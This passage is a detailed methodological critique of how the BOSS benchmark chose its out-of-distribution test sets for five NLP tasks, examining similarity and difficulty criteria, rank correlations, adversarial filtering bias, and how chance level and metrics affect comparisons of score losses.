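That difference is meaningless for a dataset of CB's size. The probe got 194 of CB's 306 examples right, a score of 63.40%. With one fewer right, it would have scored 63.07%, below its score on WANLI. The 95% margin of error is about ±5.4 points for CB and ±1.3 for WANLI, which has 5,000 test examples. CB's size is a good reason to leave it out, and Yuan and colleagues had already rejected it as a training set because it was too small. But the only reason they gave for leaving it out of the test sets was its similarity.

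SNLI would have been excluded under any version of the rules. Its similarity score is moderate, but the probe's accuracy fell by only two points on it. BioNLI and DocNLI failed only the difficulty criterion. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the probe lost little accuracy on them, but it lost 11.77 and 13.73 points, even though both datasets have only two labels, which gives the probe an advantage. BioNLI's biomedical abstracts are further from MNLI than any other candidate.

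ANLI and ContractNLI met both criteria easily. They are among the three least similar candidates, and the probe scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels on both. But the length of ContractNLI's contracts may have distorted both of its scores, which makes its result less certain.

### Named entity recognition

The probe had an F1 score of 79.89 on Few-NERD, the training set.

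| Candidate | Similarity to Few-NERD | Probe F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNER | 87.47 | 66.63 | Dropped: also Wikipedia |
| CoNLL | 73.76 | 69.10 | Kept |
| WNUT | 45.74 | 45.45 | Kept |
| E-NER | 42.29 | 48.01 | Kept |

BOSS excluded CrossNER because it shares a source with Few-NERD, and this decided the selection. Yuan and colleagues wrote that both the similarity scores and the loss of accuracy supported the exclusion, but only the similarity scores do. The probe lost 13.26 points on CrossNER and 10.79 on CoNLL, so difficulty alone would have favoured CrossNER. Named entity recognition is the only task in which the final selection was not the three lowest-scoring candidates.

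CrossNER shows that texts from one source can still be difficult. Its sentences cover artificial intelligence, literature, music, natural science and politics, and its annotators marked entities as specific as enzymes and programming languages. Judging by the embeddings, these texts are close to the rest of Wikipedia. The specialised names or the team's label mapping may have made the task hard for the probe.

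Leaving it out was still defensible, because a suite meant to test new text sources has little use for a second Wikipedia dataset, even a hard one. But the same reasoning would also exclude AdvCivil, whose texts are altered versions of the training data, and Yuan and colleagues accepted that set because of how they had made it.

CoNLL was the weakest of the three shifted sets BOSS kept for named entity recognition. It has a higher similarity score than any other candidate BOSS accepted without a special explanation, and the smallest loss of all 15 shifted sets. Either could have counted against it in another task. BOSS rejected BioNLI and DocNLI, which caused larger losses, although the comparison is only approximate because those losses are in accuracy and CoNLL's is in F1. WNUT's social-media posts and E-NER's legal documents are much further from Few-NERD than CoNLL is, and the probe lost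 more than 30 points on each.

### Extractive question answering

The probe's F1 score on SQuAD was 93.14.

| Candidate | Similarity to SQuAD | Probe F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 96.29 | 51.19 | Kept: similarity expected |
| TriviaQA | 75.72 | 73.15 | Dropped: also Wikipedia |
| NaturalQuestions | 73.50 | 64.54 | Dropped: too similar |
| HotpotQA | 72.99 | 74.08 | Dropped: also Wikipedia |
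| SearchQA | 69.22 | 37.47 | Kept |
| NewsQA | 51.98 | 63.77 | Kept |
| SQuAD Shifts | 42.83 | 89.02 | Dropped: small loss |

The decision on NaturalQuestions is the best argument for the similarity score, because the embeddings revealed a shared Wikipedia source that Yuan and colleagues had missed. They had not classed NaturalQuestions as a Wikipedia dataset, so their source rule did not exclude it. But its score of 73.50 falls between those of HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the two datasets they had excluded as Wikipedia text.

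On difficulty alone, NaturalQuestions and NewsQA would have been nearly tied for the last place in the suite. The probe scored 0.77 points higher on NaturalQuestions, a gap small enough to arise by chance, since NewsQA has only 4,212 test questions. NewsQA is much further from SQuAD, so Yuan and colleagues could sensibly use distance to choose between them. In natural language inference, however, where CB and WANLI were nearly tied, they chose the more similar dataset.

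Dropping SQuAD Shifts is the most questionable decision, because the dataset was the most distant candidate and the best controlled. Miller, Krauth and colleagues created it for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) to find out what happens when only the source of the passages changes. They took new passages from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and matched their lengths to those in SQuAD. They hired people to write and answer questions with nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as SQuAD's makers used.

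Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's leaderboard. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves, after practising on SQuAD's training questions. The table shows how far the average F1 scores fell.

| New text source | Examples | Average loss for models | Average loss for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
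| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People did almost as well on the new passages, so harder questions alone cannot explain the models' larger losses on Reddit and Amazon. On the new Wikipedia passages, the models' scores differed from their original scores by only 1.5 points on average, which shows that the new questions closely reproduced SQuAD's.

Yuan and colleagues combined the sources into one candidate, on which the probe lost only 4.12 points. They list Wikipedia among its sources, but they report 29,753 examples, exactly the total for the other three sources, so they probably left the Wikipedia questions out. If so, those questions don't explain the small loss.

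A better explanation is that the probe was stronger than most of the models that Miller and colleagues tested. Weighted by the number of examples, their models' average loss over the three sources is:

(10,065 × 3.8 + 9,803 × 14.0 + 9,885 × 17.4) / 29,753 ≈ 11.7 points

They also found that better models lost less. For each additional point on SQuAD, a model gained about 1.19 points on Reddit and 1.36 on Amazon reviews. If the probe's losses across sources had the same proportions as their models' losses, the probe would have lost about 6 points on Amazon reviews. That is still much less than its 19-point loss on HotpotQA, so SQuAD Shifts would have been the easiest candidate even if Yuan and colleagues had considered its parts separately.

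Their decision was therefore consistent with wanting a challenging test, but it meant choosing datasets whose results are harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues point out that existing question-answering datasets differ in their text and also in how their makers collected questions, whom they hired and what interface those people used. Human F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so some of the probe's 29-point loss on NewsQA probably comes from questions or answers that are difficult for people too.

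A large loss also doesn't show that a dataset detects the weaknesses researchers care about. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared results on shifted question-answering sets with known failures of question-answering models. They found that the sets varied greatly in how well they revealed reliance on shortcuts. To choose the SQuAD candidate that best reveals this reliance, researchers would need to test for the shortcuts directly.

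### Exceptions for datasets related to the training set

AdvCivil, WANLI and AdversarialQA had the highest similarity scores in their tasks, but Yuan and colleagues kept them because each was built from the training set or modelled on it. The table shows which candidate would have replaced each one without this exception, assuming all other decisions were made the same way.

| Task | Kept as an exception | Probe score | Replacement | Probe score |
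|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | AdvCivil | 57.47 | Hate Speech | 80.43 |
| Natural language inference | WANLI | 63.32 | DocNLI | 75.67 |
| Question answering | AdversarialQA | 51.19 | SQuAD Shifts | 89.02 |

All three exceptions made the suite harder. Without them, Yuan and colleagues would have had to accept datasets they considered too easy or look for more candidates.

AdvCivil also met BOSS's aim of including an adversarial dataset in each language-understanding task. AdversarialQA did the same for question answering. Its makers had asked people to write questions about SQuAD passages that would expose models' weaknesses. DynaSent was the adversarial set for sentiment analysis, and ANLI was the one for natural language inference. BOSS has no adversarial set for named entity recognition. This aim does not explain the choice of WANLI, since the inference task already had ANLI.

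There is a good case for testing on such data. Someone trying to get an abusive comment past a filter might add typos or irrelevant sentences, as Yuan and colleagues did for AdvCivil, without changing what the comment is about. These changes would barely affect a similarity score based on average meaning, yet they could make the filter fail. The score also leaves out the questions in AdversarialQA, which are the part its makers changed.

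This defence removes semantic distance as a requirement, because knowing why two datasets are similar does not make them any less similar. MNLI-mismatched also resembles MNLI for a known reason, but Yuan and colleagues left it out. The relevant difference is that models do badly on WANLI. So in practice, Yuan and colleagues allowed similarity when a dataset was hard and its similarity had an explanation.

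Putting new text sources and adversarial changes to familiar text in separate groups would have been clearer. Only the first group would need a limit on similarity. The makers of the second would need to show that their changes left the correct labels intact, as Yuan and colleagues tried to do by having annotators check AdvCivil.

The BOSS paper cites *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) as a reason to want challenging tests, but that paper supports its choices only in part. Bowman and Dahl agree that a benchmark is of little use once the best models score close to the maximum. They calculate that a few thousand examples are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as much data. A harder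 test can therefore distinguish between models with fewer examples, but AdvCivil's 823 are still fewer than Bowman and Dahl recommend.

But Bowman and Dahl oppose collecting examples because current models fail on them, and call this "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They argue that it can leave out skills the reference model has mastered, even if a complete test should include them. It can also reward a new model for making different mistakes from the reference model, since the test contains the reference model's mistakes and few of the new model's. They would rather improve ordinary in-distribution tests by designing them better, checking their labels and making them harder or larger.

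Their objection is mainly to filtering individual examples, so it applies directly to adversarially collected sets such as ANLI. Choosing whole datasets by the probe's score is a milder form of the same practice, because a dataset such as SST keeps its easy examples. A suite can also reduce the problem by mixing adversarially collected sets with others, as BOSS does with 11 of its 15 shifted sets not adversarially collected.

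### How consistent the decisions were

Yuan and colleagues published no similarity cut-off, but their decisions imply one. The table shows the highest score they accepted without a special reason and the lowest they rejected for being too similar. It includes DocNLI, which passed the similarity step but then failed on difficulty.

| Task | Highest accepted | Lowest rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | DynaSent, 57.30 | None |
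| Toxicity detection | Implicit Hate, 69.05 | OLID, 76.20 |
| Natural language inference | DocNLI, 34.91 | SNLI, 47.42 |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL, 73.76 | None |
| Question answering | SearchQA, 69.22 | NaturalQuestions, 73.50 |

Leaving aside natural language inference, which used a different encoder, a similarity limit of 70 would reproduce every decision except those on CoNLL, AdvCivil and AdversarialQA. The decisions were more consistent than the lack of a stated threshold might suggest. But BOSS kept CoNLL even though it scored 0.26 points higher than NaturalQuestions, which was excluded because of its score. Applying the limit to CoNLL would have left only two shifted sets for named entity recognition.

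For inference, any limit between DocNLI's 34.91 and SNLI's 47.42 would fit BOSS's choices, except for WANLI. A different encoder needs its own limit, but Yuan and colleagues did not explain how they decided that 47.42 was high on the new scale. They could have compared the candidates' scores with those between random halves of the same dataset, between genres within MNLI, and between unrelated datasets.

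BOSS had no consistent threshold for difficulty either. It treated losses of 11.77 points on BioNLI and 13.73 on DocNLI as small, but kept CoNLL with a loss of 10.79. This matters less if difficulty only ranks candidates for a fixed number of places, as it mostly did, because selection then depends on the competition within each task. CoNLL had little competition, while NaturalQuestions was left out despite a loss of 28.60.

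We can gauge each criterion's contribution by applying it alone. Taking the three sets with the lowest probe scores in each task gives 14 of BOSS's 15 shifted sets, with CrossNER replacing CoNLL. Taking the three with the lowest similarity scores gives only 10, and adds IMDb, HSOL, Hate Speech, BioNLI and SQuAD Shifts, all of which Yuan and colleagues dropped.

BOSS also considered similarity, but most of the candidates it rejected as too similar were also fairly easy for the probe, so both criteria led to the same result. One could therefore predict almost the whole suite from the probe scores alone. Similarity could have changed the outcome in the near-ties involving CB and NaturalQuestions if the probe scores had been slightly different.

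### Whether similar datasets were easier

If greater distance makes a test harder, the probe should score higher on datasets that are more similar to its training set. A rank correlation can test this. It is 1 if the candidates have the same order by similarity and by probe score, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n candidates without ties, where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks, the formula is:

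ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For sentiment analysis, the ranks are:

| Candidate | Rank by similarity | Rank by probe score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DynaSent | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Yelp | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| IMDb | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SST | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| SemEval | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (6 × 35) = 0.37. DynaSent accounts for 16 of the 22, because it is the second most similar candidate and the hardest. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.90.

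The same calculation gives these results for all five tasks:

| Task | Candidates | Rank correlation | Without the adversarially collected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 6 | 0.37 | 0.90 (without DynaSent) |
| Toxicity detection | 7 | −0.32 | 0.09 (without AdvCivil) |
| Natural language inference | 7 | 0.04 | −0.20 (without ANLI) |
| Named entity recognition | 4 | 0.60 | No such set |
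| Question answering | 7 | −0.29 | −0.09 (without AdversarialQA) |

Similarity and difficulty have no consistent relationship across the tasks. Two of the correlations are negative, which would mean that more similar datasets were harder. Excluding the adversarially collected datasets makes sense, because their makers sought difficulty directly and often started from familiar text, but it produces a strong positive correlation only in sentiment analysis. In natural language inference, it makes the correlation more negative, because it removes ANLI, which was both distant and hard, as the hypothesis predicts.

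These figures prove little because they come from so few datasets. With seven candidates, a correlation must be about 0.79 or more in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none is close to that. With four candidates, even a perfect correlation would not be significant. If the ranking by score were random, the chance of a correlation of at least 0.60, the figure for named entity recognition, would be 5 in 24.

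The correlation of 0.90 for sentiment analysis is more suggestive, since only 5 of the 120 possible orders of five datasets would give a positive correlation at least that strong. But counting equally strong negative correlations as well raises the probability to about 8%, and 0.90 was the highest of four results obtained by removing a dataset. DSC and IMDb also have no neutral reviews, which probably raised the probe's scores on them.

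Removing a single dataset can change the correlation substantially. In question answering, it is −0.09 without AdversarialQA and 0.60 without SQuAD Shifts as well. Unlike the other candidates, SQuAD Shifts uses different text sources from SQuAD but keeps its way of writing questions. This suggests that question style and collection method may affect difficulty more than the distance between passages does, but excluding two of seven datasets cannot establish that.

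This comparison, like Pokharel and Agrawal's experiments, is too small to settle whether distance predicts difficulty, but it gives no reason to expect BOSS's version of cosine to predict difficulty reliably.

Yuan and colleagues were therefore right to run a probe instead of assuming that distant datasets would be hard. But when two criteria often conflict, a suite's makers need to decide in advance which takes priority. Although BOSS's written procedure put similarity first, Yuan and colleagues made three exceptions in favor of difficulty.

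## What choosing the hardest sets does to the results

Hard test sets are useful because a suite on which most models score near the maximum cannot show which model is better. Yuan and colleagues measured difficulty by one model's failures, so their suite shows how much accuracy a model can lose on new data but is a poor guide to the loss on a typical new dataset. Choosing the hardest sets can also put the model used to select them at a disadvantage and change the apparent relationship between accuracy on in-distribution data and accuracy on shifted data.

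### The case for hard test sets

GLUE-X's sentiment sets show the problem with easy tests. Yang and colleagues hired people to label 1,000 examples from each shifted test set, after giving them instructions and a few training examples. On sentiment, the people agreed with the official labels 92.36% of the time, while ELECTRA-large scored 94.67%. Seven of the 19 fine-tuned models beat the human score, and 17 scored between 89% and 95%. A better model would have little room to score higher, especially since some of the remaining errors probably come from labels that a careful reader would dispute. On the entailment sets, however, the same models scored between 58.76% and 81.52%, and none matched people.

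But choosing tests that a current model fails doesn't keep them hard for long. Bowman and Dahl recount that SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, took dataset submissions from other researchers in 2019 but had to exclude most of them because BERT already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. This difficulty criterion was much like BOSS's, yet by 2021 newer models had effectively saturated all eight tasks that passed it.

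Yuan and colleagues prioritised test sets that caused large performance drops so that their benchmark would remain useful over time. But in their experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo already did far better on DynaSent than the probe had.

### How much the choice lowers the scores

The rejected candidates also have probe scores, so BOSS's selection can be compared with other selections. The table gives the probe's average score on BOSS's three sets, on the three candidates least similar to the training set, and on all the candidates.

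| Task | In-distribution | BOSS's three sets | Three least similar | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 57.5 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Toxicity detection | 87.2 | 63.4 | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 62.9 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 64.7 |

In sentiment analysis, the probe lost 33 points on BOSS's sets and 18 on the least similar ones. The two selections are identical in named entity recognition. In the other four tasks, BOSS's sets are 5 to 15 points harder.

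Missing labels exaggerate some of these differences, because they raise the probe's scores on IMDb, DSC, BioNLI and DocNLI. Without these four datasets, the averages are:

| Task | BOSS's three sets | Three least similar | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 57.5 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Natural language inference | 45.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |

BOSS's sentiment sets are now 8 points below the average candidate instead of 18, partly because they make up three of the four datasets that remain. But they are still 14 points below the least similar sets, and in inference that gap grows from 5 points to 8. Missing labels therefore don't explain why BOSS's sets are harder than the least similar ones.

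Choosing the lowest scores also favours datasets on which the probe did badly by chance. Suppose the probe's true score is 70 on each of seven datasets, and chance variation between training runs gives each measured score an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The three lowest measured scores would average about 67.5. If the researchers trained the probe again, its average on those three datasets would return to about 70. An effect of this size could explain only a small part of BOSS's gaps, but researchers can easily avoid it by selecting datasets with one group of training runs and reporting scores from another.

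The average loss over all candidates isn't a good estimate of the loss under a typical shift either. It includes datasets from the same source as the training set, which are unusually close to it, and adversarially collected sets, which are unusually hard. To estimate a typical loss, researchers would have to define the texts a model is likely to be used on, such as reviews from shopping websites, and sample from those. For someone who wants to use an Amazon-trained model on another review site, the probe's 1.69-point loss on Yelp is more relevant than its 41-point loss on tweets.

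### Whether the selecting model is at a disadvantage

Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 100 of those questions are the same for both. If researchers keep only the 200 questions the first model got wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%, even though the two were equally accurate on the full test. Bowman and Dahl note that one could build such an unreasonable test for any model that makes mistakes.

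Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 models. They used two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice datasets about common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each dataset's test examples with a method called AFLite, using each of the 18 models in turn as the "adversary", the model that determines which examples count as easy. The procedure had four steps:

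1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every example into an embedding.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training embeddings.
3. Remove the test examples that most of these classifiers label correctly, along with the easiest training examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until few training examples are easy enough to remove.

They then tested all 18 models on what was left, using separately trained copies fine-tuned on the full training data. They averaged the results over several runs.

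Filtering made the tests much harder for every model, not just the adversary. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test data. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The order of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this could be chance, since nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45% on the hardest inference sets, and a few examples could change a model's rank. But chance should move a model in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down. Phang and colleagues found that a model tested against an adversary built from the same pretrained model almost always fell, usually by several places, and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

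Filtering also favoured examples with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and they agreed less on the examples that remained when the adversary was stronger. These examples could be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A model that scores higher on them may just be better at guessing the majority label.

There is less evidence on adversarially collected sets because few exist. ANLI, one of BOSS's inference sets, used BERT-large as the adversary in the first round of collection and RoBERTa-large in the second and third. On data from those two later rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it.

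BOSS uses whole datasets, which include many examples that the probe gets right, so any disadvantage to the probe should be smaller than in these experiments. Phang and colleagues also did not test T5, the probe in most of BOSS's tasks. BOSS's sets are at least also hard for T5-3B, a larger T5 model. In the four tasks that used a T5 probe, its average accuracy losses were only 1 to 5 points smaller than the probe's. That gap could mean that the selection was slightly unfair to the probe or that larger models are more robust.

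The selection matters more for BOSS's comparison of fine-tuned models with prompted ones. Yuan and colleagues concluded that on shifted data, large language models prompted with a few examples should take priority over small fine-tuned models. But for most tasks, the small model they tested was the probe itself, and they had left out many of the datasets on which it did well.

In sentiment analysis, Davinci3 scored 84.60% on Amazon reviews, below the probe's 90.94%, but averaged 73.7% on the three shifted sets, 16 points above the probe. The probe scored between 89% and 96% on the three rejected candidates. If Davinci3 scored as well on those as it did on Amazon, it would still lead across all six datasets, but only by about 4 points, so most of the 16-point lead would come from the choice of test sets.

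The same bias strengthens another of BOSS's findings, that training methods designed for robustness rarely beat plain fine-tuning. The test sets were chosen because plainly fine-tuned models did badly on them, which should have favoured the other methods.

### How the chosen sets shape the relation between scores

Yuan and colleagues studied whether a model that improves on its own training distribution also improves elsewhere. They produced models with a wide range of in-distribution scores by varying model size, the number of training steps and examples, and the number of trainable parameters. They then plotted each model's score on shifted data against its in-distribution score and found four patterns.

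| Relation | Shifted sets | Shifted score as the in-distribution score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sentiment, named entities, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | Rises steadily, but by less |
| Bent line | Question answering | Rises slowly, then quickly |
| V shape | Natural language inference | Falls, then rises |
| Falling line | AdvCivil | Falls |

The straight and bent categories overlap. Each sentiment plot has two rising lines, a shallow one that mostly fits the smallest T5 model and a steeper one for the larger models. Yuan and colleagues counted these plots as straight because both lines rise, but the plots also fit their description of a bent line, a slow rise followed by a faster one.

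One proposed explanation for the bent line and the V shape is that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the training distribution. In natural language inference, a model might start by checking whether the two texts share words, which makes it perform worse on the shifted sets, and later learn to judge whether one text follows from the other.

This may well be what happens on ANLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to fool models trained on other inference data. A model that learns what those models learned should get worse before it gets better, and RoBERTa-large's below-chance scores fit this. But the V is shallow. ANLI scores ranged only from about 28% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

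The V shape also depends on which inference sets BOSS kept. A model that has learned nothing would score about 33% on both MNLI and SNLI, while the probe scored 89.40% and 87.32%. Accuracy on SNLI must therefore rise steeply overall as accuracy on MNLI rises, whatever happens between those two points. If BOSS had kept SNLI, the V could not have been described as the usual pattern for inference.

The falling line on AdvCivil may come from its different mix of toxic and benign texts instead of from shortcuts.

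The scores GLUE-X lists for 19 models give a moderate positive correlation, about +0.60, between in-distribution and shifted performance on MRPC. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the two are "inversely correlated", while their appendix says only that the linear correlation is extremely weak. The inverse claim may be left over from the preprint, which tested MRPC models on entailment data as well as paraphrases. If so, changing the test sets changed the direction of the relation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the strength of the correlation depends mainly on which shifted sets researchers choose.

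On real datasets, out-of-distribution (OOD) performance can fall as in-distribution (ID) performance rises. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several cases of this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, although earlier studies had almost never reported one.

### Failures that distance and difficulty both miss

Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern can be a sign of a badly chosen test, though it seems reassuring because it implies that researchers can improve shifted accuracy by improving ordinary accuracy.

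The paper examines spurious correlations, which are patterns that help a model on its training distribution but fail elsewhere. For example, a toxicity model might learn that comments naming a certain religion are usually toxic. If the same pattern holds in the shifted test set, relying on it still improves accuracy, and the model looks robust. The paper derives conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance. It shows that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the original distribution should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted one, but most of the leading benchmarks show such a correlation. A later version of the paper recommends looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, changed the pattern.

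This criticism applies only to benchmarks meant to test reliance on spurious correlations. Accuracy on the line is a useful finding if the aim is to predict accuracy on the next website and the pattern also holds there. But an average can hide a group of texts for which the pattern fails.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each training set and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Formally, for a subset of size S, the method minimises

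corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the subset)

where the correlation is across models. To make sure that they had not just found a coincidence, they calculated the final correlation with models that had played no part in the search.

One of their datasets was a version of Civil Comments, BOSS's toxicity training set, in which the groups of people mentioned in the comments shift. They trained 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2. In a shifted set of 52,823 comments, they found a subset of 25,000 on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

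Their comparison of selection methods bears directly on BOSS's two criteria:

| How they chose the shifted examples | Correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | Strongly positive |
| Most often misclassified | Near zero |
| Farthest from the training data in embedding space | Often positive |
| OODSelect | Negative, where such a subset exists |

Selecting the hardest examples did not reveal the failures, probably because examples that nearly every model gets wrong can't separate models that rely on a shortcut from those that don't. Selecting by distance also missed the failures, because embeddings do not show which features a model associates with which label. These experiments selected individual examples, and the distance comparison used an encoder designed mainly for images, so they do not prove that BOSS's criteria fail for whole text datasets.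 But they give no reason to assume that a distant or difficult dataset tests for spurious correlations.

A negative correlation doesn't prove that there is a spurious correlation, because a change in label proportions can also make a correlation negative. In the X-ray data, 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set were labelled "No Finding", so label proportions cannot explain the reversal. The same check is important for toxicity data, where having more toxic comments in the subset could by itself produce a negative correlation, as it may in AdvCivil.

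### Choosing hard sets more fairly

Using several models to measure difficulty would make a suite less dependent on one model's weaknesses. The models should come from different families, because a larger version of the same model may make the same mistakes. In named entity recognition, for instance, E-NER was much harder than Few-NERD for BOSS's DeBERTa probe but easier than Few-NERD for T5-3B. Phang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for filtering examples, but warn that it would take more resources and would still favour examples with disputed labels. For those examples, they propose collecting more human labels and scoring models on how well they predict the whole range of human answers.

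Suite makers should also leave the models that selected the sets out of the main results. Phang and colleagues recommend against using an adversary to measure the difficulty of the dataset it helped create. Suite makers could publish the selecting models' scores separately, as a record of how the sets were chosen, and mark the results of any model built on the same pretrained base. For BOSS, this would mean comparing prompted models with a fine-tuned model other than the one used to select the sets.

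Finally, suites should include easy and medium sets and report them separately from the hard ones. BOSS's own candidates would have been enough for this in at least two tasks:

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Yelp (89.25) | SST (75.16) | SemEval (49.90), DynaSent (47.38) |
| Question answering | SQuAD Shifts (89.02) | NaturalQuestions (64.54), NewsQA (63.77) | AdversarialQA (51.19), SearchQA (37.47) |

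The numbers are the probe's scores, so other models might group the datasets differently. NaturalQuestions and SQuAD also both draw on Wikipedia, and a suite limited to new sources would have to account for this. But testing a model on the extra sets requires no further training, and the easy ones would show whether a model that does better on the hard sets has lost abilities that earlier models had. The suite's makers should keep the groups fixed once assigned, even after newer models do well on the hard sets, because otherwise scores on the hard sets would not be comparable from year to year.

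## Comparing scores across datasets and tasks

Sorting test sets into easy, medium and hard groups assumes that their scores are comparable. This is reasonable within a task if the sets share their labels and metric, but the same drop in score can mean very different things across tasks. A model that falls from 70% to 50% on a task with two equally common labels does no better than guessing, while one that falls from 95 to 75 in extractive question answering, where a guess is rarely right, still finds most of the answers.

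### Chance level

One way to correct for chance is to measure how far a score lies above guessing:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Random guessing scores 50% with two labels and 33.3% with three. Correcting for chance rescales scores so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100. The table applies this correction to three of the losses that Yuan and colleagues measured with their probe.

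| Shift | Chance | Probe's scores | Loss in points | Corrected loss | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to NewsQA | About 0 | 93.14 to 63.77 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 32% |
| MNLI to WANLI | 33.3 | 89.40 to 63.32 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 47% |
| Civil Comments to Implicit Hate | 50 | 87.15 to 63.77 | 23.4 | 46.8 | 63% |

The correction reverses the order. NewsQA caused the largest loss in points but the smallest corrected loss. The probe scored 63.77 on both NewsQA and Implicit Hate, but on Implicit Hate that score is less than 14 points above guessing.

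Scores can be compared with the result of always choosing the most common label, as well as with random guessing. Most of the Civil Comments test texts are probably benign, so labeling every comment benign would score about 89%, more than the probe did. Measured against that baseline, the probe had no skill to lose. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each label, avoids this problem because any constant answer scores 50% when there are two labels. A model that correctly labels 90% of benign texts and 60% of toxic ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%, whatever the mix of labels.

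The size of a drop also depends on the starting score and the scale used. Miller and colleagues compared models' scores on SQuAD with their scores on questions about Amazon reviews. A straight line fitted better (R² of 0.94 instead of 0.89) after they converted the scores to a probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches differences near 0 and 100. A fall from 95 to 75, which multiplies a model's errors by five, is 0.97 units on this scale, while a fall from 70 to 50, which less than doubles them, is 0.52.

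These two adjustments can disagree. On a two-label task, the fall from 70 to 50 is the worse of the two after correcting for chance but the milder on the probit scale. No single rescaling makes all losses comparable, so researchers should publish the raw scores with any corrected ones.

### Accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

GLUE uses accuracy for most of its tasks but the Matthews correlation for CoLA. With TP and TN for the correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, it is:

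MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation, equals 2 × accuracy − 1 if the two labels are equally common and a model makes as many errors on one as on the other. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% then becomes a fall from 0.80 to 0.60, or 20 points instead of 10. CoLA scores are in effect already corrected for chance, so losses on CoLA count for more in an average than losses on other tasks.

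GLUE scores the paraphrase datasets MRPC and QQP by averaging accuracy and F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which omits true negatives and therefore depends on how common paraphrases are. In *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), human annotators had nearly the same accuracy on MRPC (80.8%) and QQP (80.4%), but their F1 scores were 86.3 and 59.5, giving averages of 83.6 and 70.0. GLUE-X tests MRPC models on QQP, where a model with these results would appear to lose almost 14 points although its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

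The choice of metric also matters within a single dataset. Miller and colleagues tested XLNet, the best model on SQuAD at the time, on questions about *New York Times* articles. Its F1 score fell by nearly 10 points, but its exact match score, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, fell by 40. In many cases, the model had probably found the right part of the passage but marked the wrong beginning or end of the answer.

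### Similarity scores

BOSS's similarity scores are hard to compare across tasks because the natural language inference scores come from a different encoder and some scores cover only part of the input. The ranges also differ, since the lowest inference score is −7.17 and the lowest score in any other task is 19.43.

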